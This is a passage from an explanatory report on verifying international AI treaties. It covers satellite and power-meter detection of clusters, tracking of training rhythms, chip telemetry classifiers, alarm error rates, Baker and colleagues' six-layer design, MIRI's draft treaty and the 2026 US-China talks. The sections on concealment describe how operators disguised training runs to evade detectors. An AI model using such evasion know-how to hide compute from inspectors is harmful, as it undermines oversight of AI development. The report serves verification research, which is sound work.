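| 16 | 0.02 MW | Almost nothing | 5 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but its cooling towers would normally belong to a much bigger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The direct evidence for the limit is thin. It comes from a test of one researcher's image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

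Electricity records can help identify data centres if the host country hands them over, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters and paper mills also draw steady power, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified, some of which use up to 500 MW. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the host can close its airspace to them.

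All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put a cluster under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it.

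A hidden site matters less if an agreement sets a higher limit on computation. A site about as small as satellites can detect could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so satellites cannot enforce a limit that low. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run that size would take the same site about eight years. The search for hidden sites also becomes easier over time if the agreement tracks new chips from the factory, because inspectors then have to find only the chips sold before the agreement began.

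### The rhythm of a training run

After inspectors locate a cluster, they still have to find out whether it is training a model or running finished ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes doing this with an inspector-owned power meter on the site's electricity supply, which would have no access to data or code.

In ordinary training, all the chips pause at the same time to exchange results, and they draw about 30% less power during the pause. The whole site's power use therefore rises and falls roughly once a second. Servers that run finished models handle requests from many users at different times, so their power use fluctuates irregularly.

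A training run's beat also varies somewhat, because every cycle has to wait for the slowest chip. Overheating or a congested network can change the pace for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs when the pace was constant and only 23% when it varied moderately. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrow a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a tone as it changes:

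1. Divide five minutes of meter readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies, compared with the typical strength in that piece.
3. Find the path through the pieces, with one frequency for each, that has the greatest total strength after a penalty for every change of frequency.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of lawful recordings would pass.

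A training run scores highly because its beat stays strong and moves only gradually between neighbouring frequencies. In a lawful recording, the strongest frequency jumps around at random between pieces, so the penalties for following it cancel the gains.

With this method, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of the runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They caught every run with a steady or moderately varying pace. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is not demanding.

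These results supply the error rate that Ansari could not find in April, but only for simulated data. The researchers based the simulated training on published measurements, but they simulated inference with their own model, which they have not compared with a real site. The tracker also searches only for cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long. A cycle in the earlier worked example takes nine seconds, so inspectors monitoring that cluster would have to look for slower rhythms, which requires longer recordings. The meter also detects a rhythm regardless of its cause, so a site that processes large batches of documents with a finished model could produce a similar rhythm and set off the alarm.

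### When the operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated operators who knew exactly how the tracker worked. They tested eight concealment strategies at a total of 46 settings. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings, but the most effective concealment hid the training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

However, a frontier run lasts for weeks, so inspectors can combine many recordings. Against the same concealment, they caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Nearly all of the other 13% would have escaped this test however long it continued.

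Concealment also makes training less efficient. In an experiment on a model with only 30 million weights, the most effective concealment strategy needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model, so a 100-day run would take 193 days on the same chips. Another strategy needed 267% more, and the inspectors still caught every such run within six hours. These figures may differ for frontier models, and an operator might find a more efficient strategy that the study did not test.

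A company would probably not accept nearly double the cost for about a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection. A government that expected a decisive advantage might, so a treaty could not depend on the meter alone.

### Readings from the chips

NVIDIA's chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings a second apart during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, and used them to build a program to recognise training. The program was right 98.2% of the time. Unlike the power study, this study used real hardware, though never more than eight chips at once.

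Over five rounds, the two researchers also disguised training as other work and then improved the program. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% against kinds of disguise that were new to it, but against the hardest it ranged from 43%, which is worse than chance, to 87%.

Chip readings provide more information than a meter at the gate, but they come from the operator's own hardware. A cloud company can trust them when it checks a customer, because the customer does not control the machines. A government checking another government cannot trust them unless the chips prevent their owner from switching off or falsifying the readings.

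### What an alarm is worth

Even small error rates produce false accusations when inspectors watch many sites. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an error rate of 1% per recording would set off about three false alarms a day at each lawful site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings before raising an alarm. At their error rate of 0.1% per run, 1,000 lawful runs would yield one false accusation on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63%.

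Suppose one secret training run takes place alongside those 1,000 lawful ones, and its operator hides it as well as possible. The inspectors have an 87% chance of catching it, so any alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. The chip readings gave false alarms for 3.06% of lawful work. At that rate, the 1,000 lawful runs would produce about 31 false alarms, and only about 3% of all alarms would be real.

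Inspectors could wait for both methods to raise an alarm before accusing an operator. If the two methods' errors were independent, inspectors would accuse a lawful operator only once in about 33,000 runs. But the errors are probably related, because an unusually regular workload could mislead both methods. Requiring both alarms would also let a secret run escape if either method missed it.

An alarm alone therefore does not justify a penalty. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks, require the cluster to pause, and only then impose partial penalties.

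### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues designed a system for rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Each country would declare its large clusters and what it used them for, and the inspectors would check that the declarations were accurate and complete. The same checks could support a ban on large training runs or a much milder rule, such as a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The design has six layers:

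| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Both sides must trust the maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work to see whether the results match | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
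| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Hard for anyone else to check |

Ideally each layer could verify compliance by itself, so that a government would have to evade all six to cheat. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. In practice the layers could fail together. For example, a government that staffs a secret project with a few loyal people weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

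A state that wants to cheat will also look for the easiest way around the whole system. Perfect monitoring of declared clusters achieves little if that state has a large undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion in their review of eight proposals, including this one. The proposals concentrate on controlling known chips, but as the limits come down, enforcement would fail first at finding hidden ones.

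### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that other powerful states could join later. Its main limits are:

- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
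- a ban on keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site.

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, but it would have forbidden training GPT-4, which used about twenty times the computing limit, and DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms keep reducing the amount.

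Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the banned level. The rule therefore makes it pointless to hide a single small site, but it does not stop someone from using low-communication training to link many of them.

To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and governments would move them to monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access. If they could not determine what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and the inspectors would check that it stayed off. Gathering the chips in a few places lets an operator cut the power to all of them at once, but it also makes them easier to bomb. This conflicts with the UAE's plans to scatter its data centres and with proposals from RAND to make AI infrastructure harder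 to attack.

Countries that stayed outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt a forbidden project themselves. This resembles the proposal to deter an AI race by sabotage, but with the kind of early, visible red line that MIRI had recommended. These penalties could work against most countries, but if the United States or China broke the treaty, the other would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

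The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, since they could make a small training run dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance. Research is likely to be harder to check than clusters, because it can be done without visible infrastructure such as power lines and cooling towers.

### Secrecy, readiness and political will

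A government may refuse inspections for fear of giving its best models to a rival, because a cluster's owner may have to supply weights, data and code to prove what the cluster has been doing. Baker and colleagues propose protecting these with Confidential Computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have. The owner and the inspectors each give encrypted data to a program that both have examined. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's data, and releases only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". The British government's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic.

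Some proposals for verifying limits rely on a processor that both sides must trust. Skilled attackers could probably break the existing versions, and the Chinese government already worries about hidden vulnerabilities in American chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without such a processor. A power meter reveals far less about a cluster's activity than either method, so suspicious governments might accept it first.

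Declaring a cluster's location tells an enemy where to attack. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The objection is weak for the largest AI sites, which are already on public maps, but stronger for military sites.

The hardware's readiness may be a bigger obstacle. Ansari finds that the hardware a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips that count operations, is also the least developed. He cites an estimate that developing it would take 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough chips another four years. If chipmakers began now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

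States could start with methods that need no new technology, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying. Baker and colleagues expect these to provide some assurance fairly soon. Inspectors can also confirm that a cluster has no electricity, even if they know little about its chips. But cutting the power stops harmless work too, so the worse the technical tools are, the more harmless work states would have to give up under an agreement.

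Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would have major drawbacks in any case. It would give up useful AI systems, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, and they say even a 10% risk would justify the treaty. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or who expects safety research to keep up with AI development, has good reason to prefer a milder agreement.

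They also acknowledge that governments do not currently want such a treaty, and they propose building up to it in stages. Baker and colleagues point out that a shock can change governments' minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. There would then be no time to spend eight years developing chips, which is a good argument for starting on the technology before anyone has agreed to use it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

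Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

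The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described its aims before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and establish the incident channel. They did not include cluster inspections or limits on training.

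After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because metering power use would not reveal whether an officer had approved a strike.

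Neither government seems close to accepting limits on its own clusters. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it". Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips.

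The incident channel could still help a later agreement, because a government that wants to ask about a suspicious reading has to know whom to contact.
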